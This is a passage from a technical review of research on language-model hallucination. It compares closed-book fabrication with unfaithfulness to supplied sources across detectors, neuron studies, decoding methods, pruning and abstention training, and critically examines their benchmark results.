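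Yeh and colleagues then tested whether the measures behave as they should. Source use was higher with a document than without one, and higher for summaries than for questions. Memory use was higher without a document, and higher when the model turned structured data into prose than when it summarized. These differences were statistically significant in all four models, though with more than 65,000 tokens even a small difference would be. Late settling could also reflect a difficult word choice rather than recall from memory. As a detector, LUMINA exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 on HalluRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents. It improved on earlier methods of this type by up to 13%.

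These detectors target grounded unfaithfulness, and the signal they use may not detect fabrication. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) found in *The Map of Misbelief* that attention to the input was better suited to detecting unfaithfulness to a source. Asking the model several times and comparing the meanings of its answers worked for closed-book errors but generally failed to detect unfaithfulness to a source.

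### Does memory override the page?

Many researchers explain unfaithfulness as memory overriding the source. Yeh and colleagues conjecture that when a document is relevant, correct and sufficient, a response is more likely to be a hallucination if the model uses memory far more than the source. The success of their detector fits this conjecture, but it also fits a simpler account in which the model fails to use the source and falls back on memory. The right remedy depends on which account is correct, because reducing the model's reliance on memory would do little if it has already lost the information from the source.

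Memory override best explains errors where the source conflicts with what the model remembers. When Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 instead of the altered date for the Battle of White Mountain, the number can only have come from its weights, and the experiments on capitals show how a remembered answer can replace the one in the source. But strong current models rarely make this error when the instructions are clear, so it is unlikely to account for most of their unfaithfulness.

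The account also fits unsupported additions, except that memory has nothing to override when the document doesn't mention the detail. The added detail may not be a memory in any useful sense, since nearly everything the 2020 summarizers added was false. Such additions are closer to closed-book fabrication.

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) largely ruled out override by asking about facts from after 23 May 2024, which the models could not have learned in training. Half of the prompts included the passage with the answer, and half included only similar passages that lacked the answer. Llama-2-7B still hallucinated in 57% of its responses. Some of these errors may have come from outdated knowledge, such as the name of a previous office-holder, and the unanswerable prompts left gaps for the model to fill. But the model could depart from its source without knowing the right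 answer, or any answer.

Misreading fits least well. Wu and colleagues observed cases without any masking where the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, so the model accurately copied an irrelevant passage. Such an answer contains no fact from memory, though memory might still influence which passage the model chooses. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false sentence about a capital, it chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, and it did so by copying from the true sentence instead of recalling the fact. A similar preference could lead a model to the wrong paragraph of a long report, and neither a copying score nor a memory score would reveal this effect of memory on reading.

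Merged passages and wrong attributions are harder still to explain this way. If a report gives one company's revenue and another's profit, and a summary assigns both to the same company, every word in the summary may come from the report. The model has connected the words wrongly, as in the summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The measures described above are badly suited to finding such errors. A retrieval score counts copied tokens regardless of what the model attaches them to, and ReDeEP's source score could be high because the summary closely resembles the text.

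These errors could be common, since most of the unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues examined in news summaries misrepresented the article rather than adding to it. Some of those may be substitutions from memory, but the count is no reason to think most are. Testing this would require documents about two invented people or companies, about which the model has no stored facts. If the model still swapped their details, memory could not be the cause.

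## Detectors and neurons found on one failure and tried on the other

Researchers can also look for a shared cause by training a detector on one failure and testing it on the other. Suppose a probe is trained to recognize wrong birthdays that a model gave from memory. If it also flags unsupported details in the model's summaries, with no further training, the two failures must share something the probe can detect. But that could be something trivial, such as the length of the response. A failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret, because the detector may be a poor one.

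### Shortcuts and weak probes

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in RAGTruth, the collection of responses with hand-marked errors. A detector can score above chance just by recognizing which task a response comes from. The tasks are answering questions from passages, summarizing news, and describing businesses from structured data. Llama-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries, so a rule that flags every business description and nothing else reaches an AUROC of 0.71.

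ReDeEP, the detector based on copying heads and feed-forward layers, scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the same responses. When Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately, one version fell to 0.40 for descriptions, 0.64 for answers and 0.58 for summaries. Much of its overall score apparently came from telling the tasks apart, which even a simple probe on a model's activations could do, identifying the description task perfectly.

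Detectors can also use length as a shortcut. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found in *Grounding Probes* that ranking RAGTruth responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, and 0.71 among the answers to questions. A detector that had only learned to flag long answers would seem to transfer from one failure to the other.

Detectors also often fail to transfer between datasets that concern the same failure. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both datasets concern grounded unfaithfulness, but the detectors scored 0.48 to 0.55, which is about chance. An earlier study of Llama-2-13B, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), found that probes depended heavily on the task. Probes trained on errors that researchers had edited in were also generally poor at finding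 the model's own errors.

A probe sometimes scores poorly because it misses a signal that the activations contain. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. With all 5,120 dimensions of one model's activations, it separated good from bad training responses almost perfectly (0.9995) but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Limiting it to 512 dimensions raised its score on new responses to 0.89, with the same activations and labels.

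These better probes transferred well to questions from another collection, HaluEval, scoring 0.84 to 0.94, but scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, even though their training data included summaries. Near-random transfer is therefore no longer typical, but a moderate drop between the two failures would be hard to distinguish from the drop between two sets of summaries.

Rathmayr and colleagues' design also limits what any detector can reveal about causes. Their probes use the activations of an "observer", a separate model that is given the source, question and finished response but did not write the response. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, but the observer's activations reflect only its own processing of the response, so they cannot show what went wrong inside the model that wrote it.

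### From documents to memory

Ridder and colleagues trained their detector, RAGognizer, only on grounded responses. Its training and test data contain 18,492 responses from four models to 4,623 prompts about facts too recent for the models to have learned. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked unsupported tokens by comparing each response with its passage. On 100 responses that a person also checked, its labels had an F1 score of 95%.

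The detector is a small network attached to a middle layer of a language model. Ridder and colleagues trained the two together by minimizing

total loss = next-token loss + detection loss

so that training also changed the language model's own activations and made supported and unsupported tokens easier to separate.

They then tested the detector on questions about popular Wikipedia subjects, which models can probably answer from memory. The prompt included either a passage that agreed with the model's memory, a passage that contradicted it, or no passage. The table gives AUROC for RAGognizer and the methods they compared it with.

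| Detector | Main signal | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory | No passage | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | Text | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| HDM2-3B | Text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa-v3, contradiction | Text | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa-v3, entailment | Text | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
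| LettuceDetect-L | Text | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Text | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| INSIDE | Repeated answers, activations | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| HallucinationProbes | Activations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| RAGognizer | Activations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

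Every method scored lowest without a passage. RAGognizer fell to 0.69, still well above chance. Ridder and colleagues conclude that the signals for the two failures overlap but are not identical.

The drop in the table does not show that the two failures differ inside the model, because a detector can compare the answer with a passage when there is one and has nothing to compare it with otherwise. MiniCheck, which checks claims against a document and has no access to the activations of the model that wrote them, dropped even more, from 0.98 to 0.68.

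MiniCheck's 0.68 also weakens the case for overlap. MiniCheck uses only text and nearly matches RAGognizer's 0.69, so RAGognizer's score need not come from an internal state that the two failures share. In this test, RAGognizer also used the activations of Qwen3-4B in place of those of the model that wrote the answers. As with Rathmayr and colleagues' observer, those activations may reflect only how plausible each answer was.

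The training data could also explain part of the transfer. Half the prompts lacked the passage with the answer, so many of the errors the detector learned from were answers the model made up because the source was insufficient. Of the forms of grounded unfaithfulness, this is the closest to closed-book fabrication. Training one detector on prompts without the answer and another on prompts with it would show which kind of error transfers better.

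Training with the detector also changed how often the models made errors:

| | Llama-2-7B before | After joint training | After ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B before | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, all prompts | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Hallucinated, answer supplied | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Hallucinated, answer missing | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
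| Declined to answer | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

Ideally a model would decline half of these prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made Llama-2-7B decline far too often, and it made more errors when the passage contained the answer. Joint training reduced errors both when the answer was supplied and when it was missing, so these two forms of grounded unfaithfulness responded to the same change. Qwen3-4B made few errors to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Ridder and colleagues did not measure fabrication without a source before and after training, so the result doesn't show whether joint training reduces that too.

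### From memory to documents

The table also includes a test in the other direction, using HallucinationProbes, an earlier detector whose training treated the model's own knowledge as the standard of truth. It had the best score of the detectors without a passage, as expected, but its own score was much higher with one. That score was 12 points lower when the passage contradicted the model's memory than when the two agreed, compared with a difference of two or three points for RAGognizer and MiniCheck. This pattern would make sense if the probe measures how plausible an answer is under the model, given both the passage and its memory.

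HallucinationProbes also scored 0.83 on Ridder and colleagues' collection of recent facts, where memory couldn't help. Much of that score could come from wording, though, because the right response to half of those prompts is to decline, and a detector can easily tell "the passage does not say" from a name or a date. On questions from RAGTruth, the score was 0.78, compared with the 0.71 Rathmayr and colleagues got from length alone.

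Rathmayr and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They trained probes to predict whether closed-book answers were correct, using 428,619 examples for three of their observers and 100,000 for the fourth, and then applied the probes to RAGTruth. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, while probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, the numerical precision of the observer and the limit on dimensions. The gap shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.21 when the comparison uses RAGTruth probes without that limit.

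A score of 0.64 to 0.72 looks like partial transfer, but shortcuts alone would be enough to produce it. The RAGTruth test set contains 900 responses for each task, and the error rate for the worst task is 64.3%. That task therefore accounts for about 579 of the 942 bad responses and 321 of the 1,758 good ones. Flagging all of its responses and no others gives

AUROC = (1 + 579/942 − 321/1,758) / 2 ≈ 0.72

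This matches the best closed-book probes. Without separate scores for each task, the probes' results are poor evidence of a shared signal, though the match doesn't show that the probes rely on the task.

### Neurons that predict fabrication

A detector usually draws on thousands of activations at once. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried to narrow the signal down to a few neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward layers. They asked six models questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. Then they measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the words that contained the answer:

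contribution = length of the neuron's own output vector / length of the layer's total output vector

Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-Neurons. At most 35 in every 100,000 neurons are H-Neurons, and in some models only 1 in 100,000 is.

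To test whether the neurons were specific to trivia, they applied the classifier to biomedical questions, ordinary search questions and questions about invented things, such as who makes a non-existent medicine. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the share of responses each classifier labelled correctly.

| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
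|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Accuracy was 63% to 72% on the search questions and 66% to 76% on the biomedical ones. On questions about invented things, the classifier did very well for some models but failed for Llama-3.1-8B, where it did worse than random neurons. The high scores may be partly due to wording, because the only good response to a question about a non-existent medicine is to say that one doesn't know it. That would explain how random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%.

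Like the known-entity features in Gemma, H-Neurons may help explain fabrication. But all four sets of questions are closed-book, so these detection tests don't show whether H-Neurons also predict unfaithfulness to a source.

### When amplifying the neurons makes answers more faithful

Gao and colleagues did use sources when they changed the neurons' activity. They multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3 and measured how often a model accepted a false premise, such as cats having feathers, followed a passage with false information, gave up a correct answer when a user doubted it, and complied with harmful requests.

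All four behaviours generally became more common as the neurons became more active, though not steadily. On average, the rate rose by about 3 percentage points for each unit of the scaling factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when the response is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will give one.

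The test with false passages uses counterfactual questions from the FaithEval benchmark, in which the model must answer according to the passage. Gao and colleagues treat following the passage as a fault, whereas Hajji and colleagues, who use the same questions to study grounded unfaithfulness in *The Map of Misbelief*, treat failing to follow it as the fault. The amplified models would score better on a benchmark that measures faithfulness.

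The neurons that predict fabrication therefore seem to reduce one form of grounded unfaithfulness. If a developer switched them off to reduce fabrication, the model might contradict its sources more often. The first two tests of sameness would then give different results, because the two failures would share a component, but changing it would make one less common and the other more common.

This applies only to contradictions. A model that complies too readily should also answer more often when the source is insufficient, so scaling the same neurons could raise or lower both that form of unfaithfulness and fabrication. Gao and colleagues did not test this. They also did not report how the scaling changed the fabrication rate on ordinary closed-book questions. The closest of their four tests, on false premises, gave irregular results in some models.

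### A second look at the neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on search questions. Cavus and colleagues describe some of these results as stronger than the original ones, but they compare AUROC above chance with the original study's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different measure.

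Changing the H-Neurons had little effect. Switching them off in Gemma lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, only about one point more than switching off random neurons in the same layers, which lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity gave 49.0%.

The direction is also surprising, since one might expect a model to answer better without its "hallucination neurons". One explanation is that switching off the neurons made Gemma refuse more often. The scoring counted any explicit refusal as wrong, so accuracy would then fall even if Gemma fabricated less. Cavus and colleagues do not report refusals separately, and they did not check whether the change damaged the model's other abilities. They also did not repeat the tests with false passages, so those results have yet to be replicated.

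Their main criticism concerns which neurons the method picks. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, a classifier needs only one of them, and the penalty on weights makes it choose almost arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave substantially different lists. For any two lists, the overlap is

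overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on either list

and it averaged 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 would mean identical lists.

No neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions. Trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, trivia and search questions shared one, and biomedical and search questions shared none. The classifiers still transferred between every pair. Even with no neurons in common, the classifier trained on search questions scored 0.81 on biomedical questions, and the one trained on biomedical questions scored 0.65 on search questions.

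Classifiers can transfer without sharing neurons if the signal is spread over large groups of correlated neurons and each classifier uses a different few. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the same neurons cause both kinds of error. A lack of shared neurons between fabrication and grounded unfaithfulness wouldn't prove that the failures differ either, because even three sets of closed-book questions had no neuron in common.

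One neuron in layer 16 appeared on Gemma's lists for trivia and biomedical questions and on MedGemma's list for biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues suggest switching off that neuron alone. Doing so both when the model is given a source and when it isn't would test whether the two failures share a cause more directly than another detection experiment would.

### Does uncertainty give both failures away?

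Some detectors need no training on either failure, because they measure how uncertain a model is. Semantic entropy is one of the best known. It asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*, which can be estimated from the share of answers in that group. If ten attempts at an obscure person's birthday produce ten different dates, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If they produce the same date in ten different wordings, it is 0.

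A model that makes up a date will often make up a different one when asked again. But if a text places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model answers "Paris" all ten times, the entropy of its answers is 0 and the method misses the contradiction. We might therefore expect the method to detect fabrication better than contradictions of a source.

Hajji and colleagues tested this prediction on six models with public weights. They use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" as HalluLens does, so they compare grounded unfaithfulness with closed-book fabrication.

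For fabrication, they used HalluLens questions about Wikipedia facts and invented things, and for grounded unfaithfulness, passages that lacked the answer, contradicted common knowledge or contradicted themselves. Semantic entropy was best at detecting fabrication, and methods based on attention were better at detecting unfaithfulness. The attention methods update a running estimate of confidence with each new token:

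new confidence = α × token probability + (1 − α) × attention × previous confidence

In the original method, RAUQ, "attention" means how much the new token attends to the previous one. Hajji and colleagues replaced this with average attention to the input, reasoning that a model that attends little to its source is probably relying on memory.

On passages that contradict themselves, Qwen2.5-7B's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. Attention to the input scored 0.72, but the original RAUQ scored 0.71, so most of the advantage over semantic entropy has little to do with whether the model attends to its source. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison, which favours the attention methods.

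RAUQ did much worse when Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested it on Qwen3-4B's answers to SQuAD 2.0, where some passages lack the answer. It scored 0.59, while a combination of the best uncertainty measures reached 0.69, trained probes up to 0.78, and a language model fine-tuned as a judge 0.87. Uncertainty seems to be a weak sign of grounded unfaithfulness, no matter how it is measured.

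One of Hajji and colleagues' results does suggest a link between the failures. Mistral-7B's average uncertainty, measured with a variant of RAUQ, was low when a passage contained the answer, high for questions about invented things, and in between when the passage lacked the answer. An insufficient source seems to put the model in a state partway between reading and fabricating, though the signal was too weak to reliably separate good answers from bad ones among the questions whose passage lacked the answer.

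*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows the published AUROC for six of the detectors, averaged over four Llama and Qwen models. Verbalized confidence uses the model's answer when asked how sure it is, and SAPLMA and MIND are classifiers that use the model's activations.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries |
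|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Four of the eight datasets in the first column supply a passage, so the column does not isolate fabrication. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers such as SAPLMA separately on each dataset, so the classifiers' scores measure how detectable the errors are, not whether a detector transfers.

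Even so, repeated answers can sometimes reveal unfaithfulness as well as fabrication. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other answers by the same model support the first, does equally well in the first two columns. This may differ from what Hajji and colleagues found because the errors are of a different kind. They used passages designed to contradict the model's knowledge or themselves, and a model can misread those the same way every time. In longer responses to ordinary documents, some errors are added details, and a model that makes up a detail may well make up a different one on the next attempt, as it does when it makes up a birthday.

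## Training and decoding changes measured on both failures

A more direct way to compare the two failures is to change one thing about a model and measure both. Few experiments do this, because faithfulness researchers usually test with documents and factual accuracy researchers usually test without them. Hong and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning covered both, but instruction tuning changes many things at once.

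### Amplifying what the source changes

Some methods leave a model's weights alone and change only how it picks the next token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. With *c* for the source, *x* for the question and the text so far, and *y* for a possible next token, the method calculates

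new weight of y = p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength, and at 0 the method does nothing. Suppose a user supplies the text that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the model is choosing between two words with α = 1:

| Next word | Probability without the text | Probability with the text | Ratio | New weight | Rescaled |
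|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Mars | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 80% |

Ordinary decoding would favour "Paris". But adding the text made "Mars" four times as likely, and the method amplifies that change enough to make "Mars" more likely than "Paris".

When there is no source, both runs have the same input, so the ratio is 1 for every word, whatever α is. A birthday the model was about to invent keeps the same probability. Shi and colleagues ran no closed-book test, but the formula rules out any effect on fabrication. This doesn't show that the failures have different causes, because a method that works only through a document can't help without one, even if the causes are the same.

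When models were given a source, context-aware decoding helped most those that had mostly ignored it. On passages with a swapped name, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5 XXL, already at 73.0%, rose only to 77.1%, and on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Current models rarely override a source, so they have even less to gain on contradictions. The method also reduced unsupported additions. In one example, ordinary decoding gave a dead actor's age, which the article did not mention, and context-aware decoding left it out.

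Shi and colleagues did not test the method on passages that lack enough information to answer the question, where it could help or hurt. It amplifies whatever the passage made more likely, which might be an abstention or a wrong name that appears in the text.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler rule that adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source:

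new score of y = old score of y + bonus, if y appears in the source

The bonus can be fixed or can grow with the difference the source makes to the model's predictions. A third version also favours the source tokens that seem most relevant. Without a source, no token qualifies for the bonus, so this method can't affect closed-book answers either. The table compares the third version with context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts α automatically. It shows the percentage of correct answers, where the correct answer for an altered passage is the one the passage gives.

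| Model | Passage agrees with memory: context-aware | AdaCAD | Boosting | Altered passage: context-aware | AdaCAD | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.9 | 39.7 | 64.0 | 44.9 | 74.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 |

Boosting works best when the passage agrees with what the model remembers and worst when it doesn't, presumably because it raises the scores of words in the source without lowering the score of the remembered answer. So even within grounded unfaithfulness, the best remedy depends on the kind of error. The main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves on it. A fixed bonus seems unlikely to correct a wrong attribution, because the wrong name comes from the source too.

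Work on this family of methods continues in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). A related method, *DeCoRe* (2024), is more informative about the two failures because it can also change closed-book answers. It switches off the retrieval heads, which copy from the input, in a second copy of the model, then amplifies the difference between the two copies' outputs. This improved performance on most tasks, but only marginally on factual recall, which fits Wu and colleagues' evidence that these heads matter mainly for using a source.

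### Muting stored knowledge

Another approach is to weaken the model's memory. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions without a passage and kept the questions it answered the same way at least three times out of five. They sorted the answers by whether an accurate passage contradicted them. In the contradicted answers, more neurons were active in certain middle and later feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues switched off eight of these layers and trained the model to prefer the passage.

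The paper calls the contradicted answers unfaithful, but the model produced them from memory, so they are closed-book errors. When given the passage, the model repeated its remembered error 10.9% of the time before muting and training, and 6.2% after. Answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. If the muted layers, which are linked to closed-book errors, also drive unfaithfulness, the two failures share a component. But training alone did nearly as well (7.0% repeated errors and 69.5% matching answers), so muting added little to the final result. Muting alone also brought most of the improvement (6.3% and 68.6%).

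Huang and colleagues checked the cost on three tests that they describe as closed-book:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParamMute, layers off | ParamMute, layers back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.1 | 9.9 | 63.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 29.2 | 27.9 | 30.6 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 50.9 | 45.6 | 57.5 |

They read the average drop of 20 points as evidence that muting the layers suppresses stored knowledge. But nearly 90% of the drop comes from maths, so the layers evidently do more than store facts. None of the three tests is a plain test of factual recall, so the effect of muting on fabrication is unknown. A developer could switch the layers back on whenever there is no source.

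Pruning, which permanently removes the weights that seem least important, is an older and cruder way to weaken a model's memory. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured its effect with and without a source in four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. For questions answered from memory, they could remove 30% to 40% of the weights before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. They could remove 50% to 60% when the model had a helpful passage and 70% when it had a counterfactual one. One pruned model became better at following counterfactual passages.

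The same pattern appeared in models trained at different sizes. A model with 13 billion parameters had noticeably worse recall than one with 30 billion, but even a model with 6.7 billion did almost as well as the 30-billion model when it was given a passage. Size therefore affects recall more than reading, which is one reason a model may rank differently on the two tasks. These accuracy scores don't show how often the smaller models fabricated answers they couldn't recall.

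Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues found in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) that pruning could make summaries more faithful. They removed half the weights from five models and scored the summaries with three automatic measures. Pruned models had a significantly lower risk of hallucination in 284 of 300 comparisons. When people compared 100 pairs of summaries, they judged that the original Llama-2-7B's summary had more unsupported content in 31 cases and the pruned version's in 14. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 12 and 10. The pruned models' summaries also left out important information more often.

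Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces the model to rely on the article. At 50% pruning, the summaries stayed closer to the article's wording. But in the Llama-2 models, overlap with the article fell until about 30% of the weights were gone, and the risk of hallucination fell over the same range, so closer copying can't fully explain the lower risk. Chrysostomou and colleagues did not measure closed-book knowledge. Their pruned models had probably lost some, judging by the results of Jin, Clement and colleagues, who used the same pruning methods, but nobody counted both fabrications and unsupported claims in the same pruned models.

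### Methods that strengthen recall

Other methods try to get more of what a model knows into its answers. DoLa compares the model's final prediction with one taken from an earlier layer:

new score of y = log p_final(y) − log p_early(y)

Context-aware decoding amplifies the source's effect on the model's predictions. DoLa amplifies what the later layers add to those predictions, on the theory that facts emerge in those layers. ICD takes a version of the model made to hallucinate and subtracts its predictions from the original model's. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads in a direction associated with true answers, and TruthX edits the output of both attention and feed-forward layers.

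Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested all four with and without supplied facts in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*. In one example, a supplied fact was that the official language of the United States is German. The question asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of a television show's creator is a citizen. To answer "German", the model had to combine several facts, some of them false. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-chat.

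| Method | Picks the best answer on TruthfulQA | Supported facts in biographies | Follows the supplied facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 63.8 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 61.3 | 66.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 65.3 | 32.7 |

TruthX improved TruthfulQA scores the most and did by far the most damage to faithfulness. But the table doesn't show a simple exchange of one for the other, because DoLa and ITI scored lower in all three columns. (On another TruthfulQA measure, DoLa did improve.)

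In the 13-billion-parameter model, DoLa raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 52.5% to 59.8%. However, the model responded to only 55.8% of the requests, down from 77.0%, so some of the improvement may come from skipping people who are harder to write about. ITI is the study's clearest case of one change making closed-book answers better and grounded answers worse. It raised the share of supported facts to 55.3% without reducing responses, but the share of answers that followed the supplied facts fell from 86.1% to 74.2%.

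The questions take several steps, so a method that merely damaged the model's reasoning would also lower the figures in the last column. Bi and colleagues tried another procedure that handles one step at a time, and every method still caused a large drop. They also found that every method raised the probability of the remembered answer and lowered that of the supplied one, which suggests that the models were reverting to memory. The tests cover only contradictions, so they don't show whether these methods affect unsupported additions or answers from an insufficient source.

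### Teaching models to abstain

Recall methods aim to make more answers correct, but training can also reduce fabrication by making a model answer less often. *KnowRL* (2025) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on SimpleQA, which consists of short closed-book questions. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses, raised wrong answers from 59% to 81%. FactTune-FS, a method aimed at factual accuracy, lowered them to 44%. Correct answers stayed between about 2% and 6%, so nearly all the change came from abstention, which fell from 36% to 13% with preference training and rose to 54% with FactTune-FS. The comparison did not test the models on grounded tasks.

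*TruthRL* (2025) shows that the training reward can discourage a model from abstaining. When wrong answers and abstentions received the same penalty, the model almost stopped abstaining. When abstentions scored 0 and wrong answers scored −1, it kept abstaining on some questions. This experiment directly supports Kalai and colleagues' scoring account.

The size of the penalty may matter less than their calculation implies. In a common type of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose it gives two wrong answers, which score −1 each, and abstains once, which scores 0. The abstention beats the average by 0.67, and dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.47 gives an advantage of 1.4. If the abstention had scored −0.9 instead, the gap and the standard deviation would shrink by the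 same factor, leaving the advantage at 1.4. *KARL* (2026) finds that this can push a model into abstaining so often early in training that it stops learning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on both kinds of task. A short answer scored 1 point if correct, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 if wrong, so guessing scored higher on average than abstaining only when the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. A long answer scored a point only if another model, gpt-oss-120b, found support for every claim, and lost part of that point if it was garbled or contained too little information. For some long answers, the model being trained was given the reference text, and for others only the judge had it.

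| | MiMo-7B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5% | 27.9% | 65.9% | 28.9% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5% | 45.9% | 33.7% | 45.4% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1% | 14.2% | 70.6% | 13.0% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| FACTS documents, every claim supported | 35.0% | 79.4% | 47.1% | 79.4% |
| FACTS documents, unsupported claims | 14.8% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
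| FACTS documents, claims per answer | 14.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

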